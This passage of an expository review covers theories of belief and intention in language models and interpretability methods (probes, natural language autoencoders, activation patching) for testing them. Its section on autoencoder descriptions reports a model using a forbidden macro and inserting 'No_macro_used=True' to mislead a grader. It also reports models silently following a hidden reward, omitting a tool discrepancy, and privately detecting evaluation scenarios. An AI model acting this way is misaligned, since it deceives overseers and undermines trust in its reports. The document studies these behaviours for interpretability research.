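For intention, Ward and colleagues offer a causal definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would have made the alternative at least as good for the agent. Writing π for what the agent did, π̂ for an alternative, U for utility and O for the outcome, the core of the condition is

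E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed at the value it takes under π]

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurance is worth 100 to him and the garage 40, the fire gains him 60 and doing nothing gains him 0. With the insurance guaranteed, doing nothing would gain him 100, which is at least as much as the 60 from the fire, so he intended to collect the insurance. With the destruction of Alice's car guaranteed instead, doing nothing would still gain him 0, which is less than 60, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons at once, by using the smallest set of outcomes that together satisfy the condition.

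The utilities of a language model are unknown, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain in utility. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) introduced benchmarks based on the same idea to test whether models' intentions are consistent.

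The definition can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In Woodward's terms, this was a bad intervention, because the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. This is a persistent problem with interventions on prompts, and one reason to intervene on activations instead.

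### Five tests

The following five tests synthesize the accounts above, though no author proposes them as a set, and they are stated so that an experiment on activations can pass or fail them. All five use the same story. Ana leaves a letter in the desk and goes out, and while she is away her sister Ruth moves it to the piano stool. A second version is the same except that Ana leaves the letter in the shed. An experimenter takes an activation that seems to represent Ana's belief from the model's run on the second version and copies it into the run on the first.

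A state passes the *content test* if changing it changes the text in the way the state's content predicts, including in new cases. The test comes from the examples of Dretske's soprano and Davidson's climber. The activation passes if, after the change, Ana goes to the shed, tells a visitor that the letter is there, and takes the shed key with her, and if the same procedure works in a story about a hidden passport. It fails if the change only makes the word "shed" more likely, so that, for example, Ana looks for the shed in the desk.

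The story includes Ruth for the *agent test*, which checks whether the effect is tied to the agent whose state the activation is supposed to represent. Ruth knows that the letter is in the piano stool, and nothing has happened to change her mind. If Ana goes to the shed while Ruth still acts as though the letter were in the piano stool, the activation passes. If both sisters act as though the letter were in the shed, the experimenter has found a representation of the letter's location rather than of one sister's belief about it.

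In the *specificity test*, the experimenter substitutes an activation that should not work, so Ana should still go to the desk. It can be a random vector of the same length or, for a more demanding test, a non-mental counterpart, such as the activation from a story in which an old photograph shows the letter in the shed but Ana doesn't believe it is there. If the photograph's activation sends Ana to the shed just as reliably, the model is probably using a general mechanism for out-of-date information. Failing the test means that the mechanism isn't specific to minds, but the state may still affect the text and its content may still matter. Some of the mechanisms people use to think about one another may not be specific to minds either.

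The *natural-use test* comes from Harding's condition of use. A state passes if it affects the text at the values it takes without intervention, and if removing it changes the text. Suppose the experimenter leaves the story alone and removes only the activation's information about Ana's belief. If the model no longer reliably sends Ana to the desk, it was relying on that information. A vector would fail the test if it changed where Ana went only at ten times the strength found in any ordinary text, and if removing it changed nothing. Its effect would show that the model can be steered, but would be little evidence of how the model normally writes.

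Finally, the *combination test* is whether the state acts jointly with other states, so that the same belief leads to different text when the desire differs. Both Bratman's model and Herrmann and Levinstein's remarks on use imply that it should. Suppose Ana can work either at the desk or in the shed, and the story so far ends with "She went to the". The table gives invented values for the logit of "shed" minus the logit of "desk".

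| | Ana wants to read the letter | Ana can't bear to be near the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana believes it is in the shed | +3 | −3 |
| Ana believes it is in the desk | −3 | +3 |

Changing the belief from desk to shed moves the difference by +6 in the left column and by −6 in the right, so the interaction between belief and desire is 6 − (−6) = 12. A vector that only promoted the word "shed" would add the same amount in both columns, for an interaction of 0. An experimenter who tested only stories in which Ana wants the letter couldn't distinguish a change in belief from promotion of the word, and one who averaged over both desires would conclude that the belief has no effect. The comparison should use logits, because two influences that add in logits can appear to interact once the model converts the logits to probabilities.

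A belief could pass all five tests, so passing them doesn't show that a state is an intention. Showing that would take further evidence of commitment, such as the model finding another route to the goal when the text blocks the first one. An experimenter can also use Ward and colleagues' method, bringing about the supposed goal early and checking whether the model stops generating text that leads towards it.

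### Whose state is it?

If some state did all this, it would still be unclear who has the belief or the intention. Andreas denies that it is the model. He argues that his encyclopedia network couldn't be an agent with communicative intent because it didn't even have a consistent view of its toy world across documents. He also sees no reason to expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to have, as a whole, any belief about a given proposition. In his view, beliefs exist "only for individual agents being modeled in context".

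*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that the intent behind a language model's text typically comes from the human operator, because the model has no will of its own and produces text only when prompted. This argument was more persuasive when models did little but complete prompts. It is also compatible with C2, since an operator's request could affect the text by leading the model to represent a speaker with certain aims.

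Many critics would say that a model of an intention is not itself an intention, just as a model of a storm is not wet. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) grants that language models may increasingly learn to model communicative intentions to predict words, but allows that one can still deny that they intend anything. Someone might hold that intending requires consciousness, goals of one's own, or a representation of oneself.

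The objection has some force. A novelist who writes a murderer's confession has a detailed representation of the murderer's intention, and that representation causes the words on the page. It might pass all five tests. But the novelist herself intends to write a convincing scene, not to kill anyone, and her intention is a different state, which the tests would have to pick out.

One reply is that the analogy with storms fails for speech. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and a murderer in a novel can't harm a real person, but a simulated speaker's words reach a real reader. If a representation of the wish to reassure someone selects the words, adjusts them when they aren't working and ends the reassurance once the reader is calm, it does much of what a speaker's own wish would do.

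Others reply to the suggestion that a system trained to predict words can't have intentions. Herrmann and Levinstein call the parallel argument about belief a mistake, because a system's training objective doesn't determine how the system achieves it. For example, evolution favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that large models probably plan implicitly, though in a less sophisticated way than people do. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* warns against holding models to a higher standard than children, to whom we readily attribute such intentions.

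How much the inner evidence matters depends on one's theory of mind. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside. *Representationalists* also require inner states with the right content and the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, considered both inner representations and dispositions to act, and found the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. Activation experiments address the representationalist's question directly, but Friedman and Duede doubt that they can answer it alone. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Acceptance can guide behaviour much as belief does, but unlike belief it changes with the practical stakes, and an experiment in a single context would miss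 this difference.

Beckmann and Butlin (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026) ask which entity would have these states, if they exist. One candidate is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that successive steps of a conversation share little besides the transcript, and that this connection is too weak for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads carry much more than words from one token to the next. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. If a service switches models mid-conversation, the new model receives the words but has to compute its own inner states, and may form a different plan for the rest of the sentence.

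Their other two candidates rely on *personas*, stable characters that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. On the *instance-persona* view, a new mind begins when the persona changes within a conversation, so, oddly, it starts out with access to another mind's memories. On the *model-persona* view, one mind consists of all the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, so that mind could believe contradictory things in two conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among the three. C2 doesn't require a choice, because it concerns how a state is related to the text and not who owns the state, but an experimenter still has to know which agent a state describes. In a small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin, a direction that tracked the assistant's persona while the model was writing seemed to track the user while the model was reading the user's messages.

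## Reading inner states without changing them

Experimenters have to find a model's representation of Ana's belief before they can swap or remove it. They usually train a probe on the model's activations from a few thousand stories, each labelled with what the character believes. If the probe then predicts the character's belief in stories it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that belief.

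A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it decodes. The probe can combine the numbers in an activation in whatever way best predicts the label, and the model's later layers may not combine them that way. Similarly, someone listening to a recorded phone call might work out the caller's city from the sirens, even though the sirens didn't affect what either person said. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task. It also points out that the input to a deterministic model constrains all its activations, so they can't contain information that was absent from the text. Decoding Ana's belief is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since anyone can read in the story where she left the letter.

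### Safeguards for probes

A flexible enough probe can also do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the labels are random and a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They then compared the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

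According to Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more flexible ones tend to have low selectivity even when they are accurate. Comparing probes with a control can still reveal mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a control probe did at least as well as the probes trained to identify an object's colour on all six models tested. Those probes had the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours to choose from.

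Other safeguards compare the probe with simpler predictors. If text length, token position or word counts predict the label equally well, the probe may have detected only those features. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed it from the activations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. This is a form of ablation, so it goes beyond reading the activations.

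### Descriptions in ordinary English

A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method, developed at Anthropic, that needs no list of properties. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in the place where a token would normally go and writes a description of it, a few hundred words at most. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the average of

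‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that a description can't support a good reconstruction unless it contains a lot of information about the activation.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each text stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer more the closer the reconstructor's output was to the original activation, while the reconstructor kept learning from the verbalizer's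 latest descriptions. This raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. A penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point helped keep the descriptions readable.

The descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender and occupation, when the context revealed them. They also referred to the language of a coming answer in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected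 that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

Other descriptions concerned the model's own situation. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. According to the descriptions, this line was a way to mislead whoever was grading the task.

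### How far to trust the descriptions

There is no ground truth for what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. In 10 of 16 real evaluations it flagged more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural lowered the share of flagged responses or left it the same. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved that share in the expected direction.

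These results are encouraging, but each has a less interesting explanation. Evaluations look different from ordinary requests, so descriptions that only tracked how much the text resembled a test would pass the first two checks. In the steering experiment, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer describes, so we would expect the descriptions to change. The rate also can't measure how strongly a model suspects something. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model wrote down its suspicions, apparently because 50 random points often missed the relevant passage.

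Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that more training didn't reduce this rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. A reader can catch these errors by checking the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that we can't strictly call a description about dogs false when the text is a baking recipe, since dogs might have played some part in the computation. A description that attributes a suspicion to the model is even harder to check.

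The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which words don't mean what they seem to. Shuffling the points of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the Claude descriptions contain little of this. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that in a small artificial setting, where the truth was known, pairs trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. A verbalizer released for public use passed the test. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't rule out a private code, though one doesn't always develop.

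The most convincing readings are those that a different method confirmed. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this reading by showing that the early answer contributed more than the tool's.

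### Writing an edited description back

Since the reconstructor turns words into activations, a researcher can edit a description and use the result to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues passed the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the activation:

h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length.

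They tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and which Opus 4.6 normally finishes with "rabbit". In the description at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". This is limited evidence about content because the edited description contained the word "mouse", and the vector may simply have promoted that word.

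A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions at the token where the model most strongly represented the reward, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. Adding the resulting vector at that one token made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number.

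The edit changed words about reward and left the words for odd and even alone, so it can't have worked by promoting the answer directly. This is the best evidence in the paper that the content of a description affects what the model does. But the model also gives odd numbers when the prompt mentions no reward, so a vector that erased the information about the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. An edit that moved the reward to, say, multiples of seven would distinguish the two. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

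### When the answer doesn't follow the state

Activations can contain facts about a writer that the model gets wrong when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age group of a blogger, the native language of an essay's writer and the period in which a book was written. The model answered either from the text or only from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations while reading the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

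These are facts about writers rather than beliefs or desires, but a model would infer such facts if C1 is right. The verbalizer is itself a full language model, so it may work out more from an activation than the later layers of Qwen3-8B do, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede. The finding also doesn't show that the information has no effect on the text, because a model that can't report a blogger's age may still use it to predict the blogger's next word, which is what C2 is about. The gap may also be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

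Descriptions have so far helped less with questions about causes. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error, then tested whether a description of the activation at the square would have revealed this. The descriptions improved early in the verbalizer's training, but neither longer training nor a better design improved them further. Bazzani and Mossing also report a similar result from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which an AI predictor had to say how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. The predictor did no better when it could also consult readings of the model's activations than when it had only the transcript.

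Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied the gap between a model's internal state and its answer in more detail, using judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a text. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The models were six open *base models*, trained only to predict text, and their *post-trained* versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. For each text, Laubrock compared a probe's classification with how strongly the model's output favored "AI" over "human".

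The measure, d', comes from the psychology of perception. Take one AI text and one human text at random, and let p be the probability that the AI text gets the higher "AI" score. Then

d' = √2 · z(p)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means that the scores run backwards. The median for the probes was 1.35 on the chats (p of about 83%), 2.66 on the newspaper segments (97%) and 3.70 on the summaries (over 99%). The models' own answers were mostly near zero, and some were well below it. The post-trained Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that it rated the AI text as more likely to be AI only about 24% of the time. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because it would lower the score of every text alike.

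Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. The activations probably contain stylistic cues rather than a representation of who wrote the text. These cues seem to be associated with AI authorship in one genre and human authorship in another, since probes trained on the newspaper segments reversed the labels on the chats. A classifier that only counted words also did as well as the probes or better.

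To find out where post-training had changed the answers, Laubrock used two models, Apertus and OLMo 2, whose developers had released intermediate versions. Here are three interventions and what they showed for the textbook summaries:

| Intervention | What Laubrock did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other | In Apertus, the first 8 of 32 layers were enough to restore the base model's performance (0.43 before fine-tuning, −0.04 after, 0.59 for the hybrid) |
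| Patching | Copied activations at chosen tokens from one version to the other | At layer 16, copying the text's tokens changed almost nothing, while copying the question and answer cue after it transferred the whole difference |
| Steering | Pushed the final token's activation along the direction separating AI from human texts | In Apertus, no clear effect before or after fine-tuning (Laubrock did not steer OLMo 2 on these texts) |

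The hybrid models' results call for some caution, because a hybrid that combined only the first layer of fine-tuned Apertus with the base model's upper layers scored 0.73, better than either original model. The patching results are easier to interpret. By the middle of the network, the difference lay in the information from the text that the model had carried to the later tokens. In Apertus's lower layers, part of the difference was also in the activations at the text's own tokens.

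Steering did have an effect in other models. In 6 of 17 combinations of model, texts and layer, the authorship direction moved the answer more than control directions did, and in all six, pushing towards "AI" made the model favour "human". Laubrock points out that this isn't independent evidence that the models read the direction backwards, because the direction came from the position that produces the answer. If the answers there are reversed, the direction will be too.

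A second task gives a clearer example. Probes perfectly separated true from false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", in all six base models. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's scored −0.88. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and to the maximum of 4.54, while the probes stayed perfect. Probes could therefore read the information before the models' answers reflected it. But fine-tuning had changed more than how the model used the information. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the fine-tuned model to the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same procedure never transferred more than 23%.

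Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the OLMo 2 base model's fine-tuning data. The model's score rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the summaries. On the chats it fell to −0.58, although a probe could still decode authorship there about as well as before. The model had learned to use cues that work for news but mislead on chats. A small amount of training can determine whether a model uses decodable information well, badly or hardly at all, and a probe wouldn't reveal which.

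### Beliefs, values and moves

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar gap in something closer to Bratman's model, with beliefs, desires and actions. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze printed as text, where it had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning. Probes estimated what it believed about its position, the key and the door. For its desires, the researchers worked backwards from its moves to the values of different situations that would best explain them. They then calculated

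belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

with both expectations based on the decoded belief. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the model thinks it is in a spot where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it thinks the reverse. Going right then has an expected value of 0.7 and going up 0.3. If the model goes up, the gap is 0.4.

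Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. The model may have become better at acting on its beliefs, but some of the improvement may come from a better estimate of its values. The estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, where random guessing would get 25%. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose to walk into it.

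The researchers also measured how decided the model was by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing a choice. A readout from the last twelve tokens of reasoning predicted the model's decidedness with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical ordering). The length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64, and position gave 0.37, so the readout carried information that these cruder measures did not, though perhaps less than 0.77 suggests.

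Changing the activations at those tokens had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the activations at all twelve tokens with those from a case where the model preferred a different move produced that move in 20.8% of cases. By contrast, adding one sentence recommending the runner-up to the reasoning changed the choice every time the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

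The steering result is weak evidence that the decoded state is unused, and Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the state does nothing. No steering direction is known to work in this model, so they had no positive control, and the failure may lie with the method. The readout also predicts how decided the model is, while the steering tried to change which move it picks, and a state could encode how decided the model is without encoding the move. Finally, editing twelve tokens leaves the rest of the reasoning in place, where attention heads can read it again.

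### What decoding can contribute to the five tests

A probe can check a precondition for the *agent test*. In the story of the letter, a readout of Ana's belief should give the desk, and a readout of Ruth's should give the piano stool. If no probe can tell the sisters' beliefs apart at some place in the model, there is little reason to expect a patch there to change one belief without changing the other.

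Decoding also bears on the *specificity test*. If a probe trained on beliefs also works on stories about outdated photographs, that is reason to suspect the model uses one format for both. For the *natural-use test*, decoding shows what values a state takes in ordinary text, which an experimenter needs to know to tell a realistic intervention from an extreme one. She would still have to remove the state to find out whether the text depends on it. The comparison of beliefs, values and moves in the maze is a correlational version of the *combination test*. It would become a causal test if the researchers changed the belief while holding the values fixed.

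Decoding alone can't address the *content test*, which concerns how the text changes when the state does. The edited reward descriptions are relevant to this test only because the researchers wrote them back into the model.

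## Swapping a character's belief between two runs

The content test requires changing a state inside the model and checking whether the text changes to match. Li, Nye and Andreas ran an early experiment of this kind in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They fine-tuned two older transformers, BART and T5, on instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. Each text began by listing every beaker's contents. A probe on the activations for a beaker's entry in this list could recover what the beaker contained several instructions later about 75% of the time. Assuming that nothing had changed gave 63%, so the activations encoded some of the instructions' effects.

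Li and colleagues then wrote pairs of texts with the same list. One text ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the other with the second. They ran a model on the first text but replaced its activations for the second beaker's entry with those from the other text. If the model relied on these activations, it should have continued as though both beakers were empty, which was true in neither text. With the swap, 75.4% of T5's continuations and 57.7% of BART's were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 16% to 38% without it.

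Andreas offered this experiment as evidence for C2 in the case of beliefs, and wrote that the edited models never gave an instruction to pour from a beaker edited to be empty. But in the original results, 15.5% of T5's continuations and 35.2% of BART's were inconsistent with an empty second beaker after the swap. The experiment has an advantage over most later ones because the models wrote whatever came next instead of answering a question. But the texts have no characters, so the activations represent beakers, and only loosely what somebody believes about them.

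*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) studies characters who can hold false beliefs, using BigToM, a collection of short stories for testing whether models can reason about beliefs. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. In Mistral-7B, a small open model, probes on many attention heads could predict whether a statement about the pitcher was true. Only probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers could predict whether Noor believed it, with over 80% accuracy.

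Without steering, Mistral chose the right one of two answers in only 33% of the false-belief stories. Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative heads along the direction for "the character believes this and it is false", which raised that figure to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. A random direction had no effect, and neither did the direction for "the character believes this" alone. The direction that worked represents disagreement between Noor's belief and the world, and is not specific to milk. In DeepSeek-7B, steering raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. This looks more like a change in which answer the model tends to choose than better tracking of what Noor believes.

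### Bob, Carla and two drinks

To change the content of a belief, an experimenter needs pairs of stories that differ only in the relevant detail, which are hard to make from ordinary stories. If a gate opens and causes a flood, the rest of the story no longer makes sense in a version where the gate stays shut. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of very simple stories in which they could change each element separately.

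In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what Bob believes the bottle contains, and the right answer is "beer". If the question is about Bob and the cup instead, the right answer is "unknown", because the model's instructions limit each character's beliefs to what that character does or can observe. The researchers generated the stories by filling templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (here, the drinks). Some stories also include sentences about whether each character can see what the other is doing.

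Many models can't answer these questions reliably. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 35% correctly without the sentences about seeing and 9% with them. Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which all scored at least 88% in both conditions. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, drawn only from those whose questions the model answered correctly.

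Their method, *causal abstraction*, begins with a guess about the algorithm that the model follows. The algorithm has variables, such as "which drink in the story, first or second, is the answer". Anyone can calculate what the algorithm would answer if one of its variables took the value it has for a different story. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap inside the model by activation patching and compares the two answers:

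interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs in which the patched model and the altered algorithm give the same answer) / (all pairs)

A score of 1 means that the activation behaves exactly as the variable does in the cases tested. This measure is stricter than the size of a patch's effect, because an effect the algorithm didn't predict doesn't raise the score. Even a score of 1 can't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, since a different algorithm might make the same predictions about the 80 pairs.

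### How the model gets from "Bob" to "beer"

In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, the experiments support the following account:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. These labels are called *ordering IDs*. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. Patching detects the labels at the names of the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34.
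2. The model brings the labels together at the drinks. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "beer" includes copies of Bob's label and the bottle's label, as well as the beer's own.
3. When the question comes, the labels of "Bob" and "bottle" pass through the words of the question to the last token, arriving by layer 34. Attention heads find the drink that has matching labels and bring back its ordering ID, "first drink". The last token carries this ID in layers 34 to 52.
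4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use the ID to find the first drink in the story and retrieve the word "beer".

The model looks something up in both of the last two steps, and Prakash and colleagues call this operation a *lookback*. It needs two copies of the same label. The model stores one copy, the *address*, beside some content that it may need later, the *payload*. It sends the other copy, the *pointer*, to a later token. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query vector q, and turns the activation at each earlier token s into a key vector k_s. The attention it pays to each token is

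weight on s ∝ exp(q·k_s / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A matching address gives a large q·k_s, and the exponential exaggerates the difference. If the expression in brackets came to 6 for "beer" and 2 for "coffee" (invented numbers), the head would give "beer" e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of "coffee", and so retrieve mostly what is stored at "beer".

The model processes the story before the question, and the question could pair either character with either container. If the model stores labelled contents, it doesn't have to combine them until the question specifies the pair.

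### An answer that is right in neither story

The most important experiment tests whether the last token carries a pointer. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The answer to the same question is now "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the run on the tea story into the run on the original, one layer at a time.

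Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer", even though Carla's cup contains coffee in the original story and tea in the other. This answer makes sense if the patch carried a pointer to the first drink, which is tea in the tea story and beer in the original. The patch can't have carried the word "beer" itself, because the tea story contains no beer. Patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs, as expected if the model had by then replaced the pointer with the word it pointed to.

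If the patch had copied an answer, the model would have produced "tea" at every layer where the patch had an effect. A vector that promoted a particular word would have had to promote "beer" in this story and a different drink in the next. Damage is harder to rule out because the story contains only two drinks, so a patch that only disrupted the model's retrieval of "coffee" would probably lead it to answer "beer". Stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks are a better test, because losing one drink would leave two, and the algorithm predicts which of them the model will name. Prakash and colleagues ran this test in Qwen2.5-14B and found the same mechanism.

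They tested the earlier steps by moving labels without changing the words. For example, they reversed the order of the two sentences, so that "beer" became the second drink and "coffee" the first, then copied the activation at each drink into the same word in the original story. If those activations mattered only because they encoded the words, the answer should have stayed the same. But copying them in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to the other drink.

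A similar swap at the names of the characters and containers didn't reliably change the answer. The algorithm predicts this too, since the address and the pointer are both copies of the labels at the names. Changing those labels changes both copies, so they still match. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched to the other drink. It's hard to see how word associations could explain both results.

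### When Bob can see Carla

So far, a character's belief amounts to a record of what that character did. It becomes more like a belief when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his. Bob now knows what is in the cup, although he never touched it, so the right answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues paired stories in which the character being asked about could see the other character with stories in which they couldn't. They patched activations from the stories with visibility into those without it and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching only the sentences about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and the tokens after it worked from layer 31 onwards. Neither patch worked alone between those two ranges, but patching both places together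 worked at every layer from 10 up.

The gap suggests another lookback. Early on, the model forms a *visibility ID* at the sentence about seeing, then copies it to the question as a pointer. Once both copies exist, replacing only one means the pointer and address no longer match, so the model retrieves nothing. After about layer 31, the retrieval is over and the information about what Bob saw is already at the question.

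It is unclear exactly what the model retrieves. When the researchers blocked attention from the second sentence about seeing to the sentences before it, accuracy fell. This led them to speculate that the model retrieves Carla's ordering ID and uses it to look up what Carla did. With only two characters, they couldn't distinguish this from other possibilities. The explanation is therefore least complete for the step in which Bob's seeing something changes what the model attributes to him, which is the step that matters most for calling this belief tracking.

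### Beliefs that conflict with the facts

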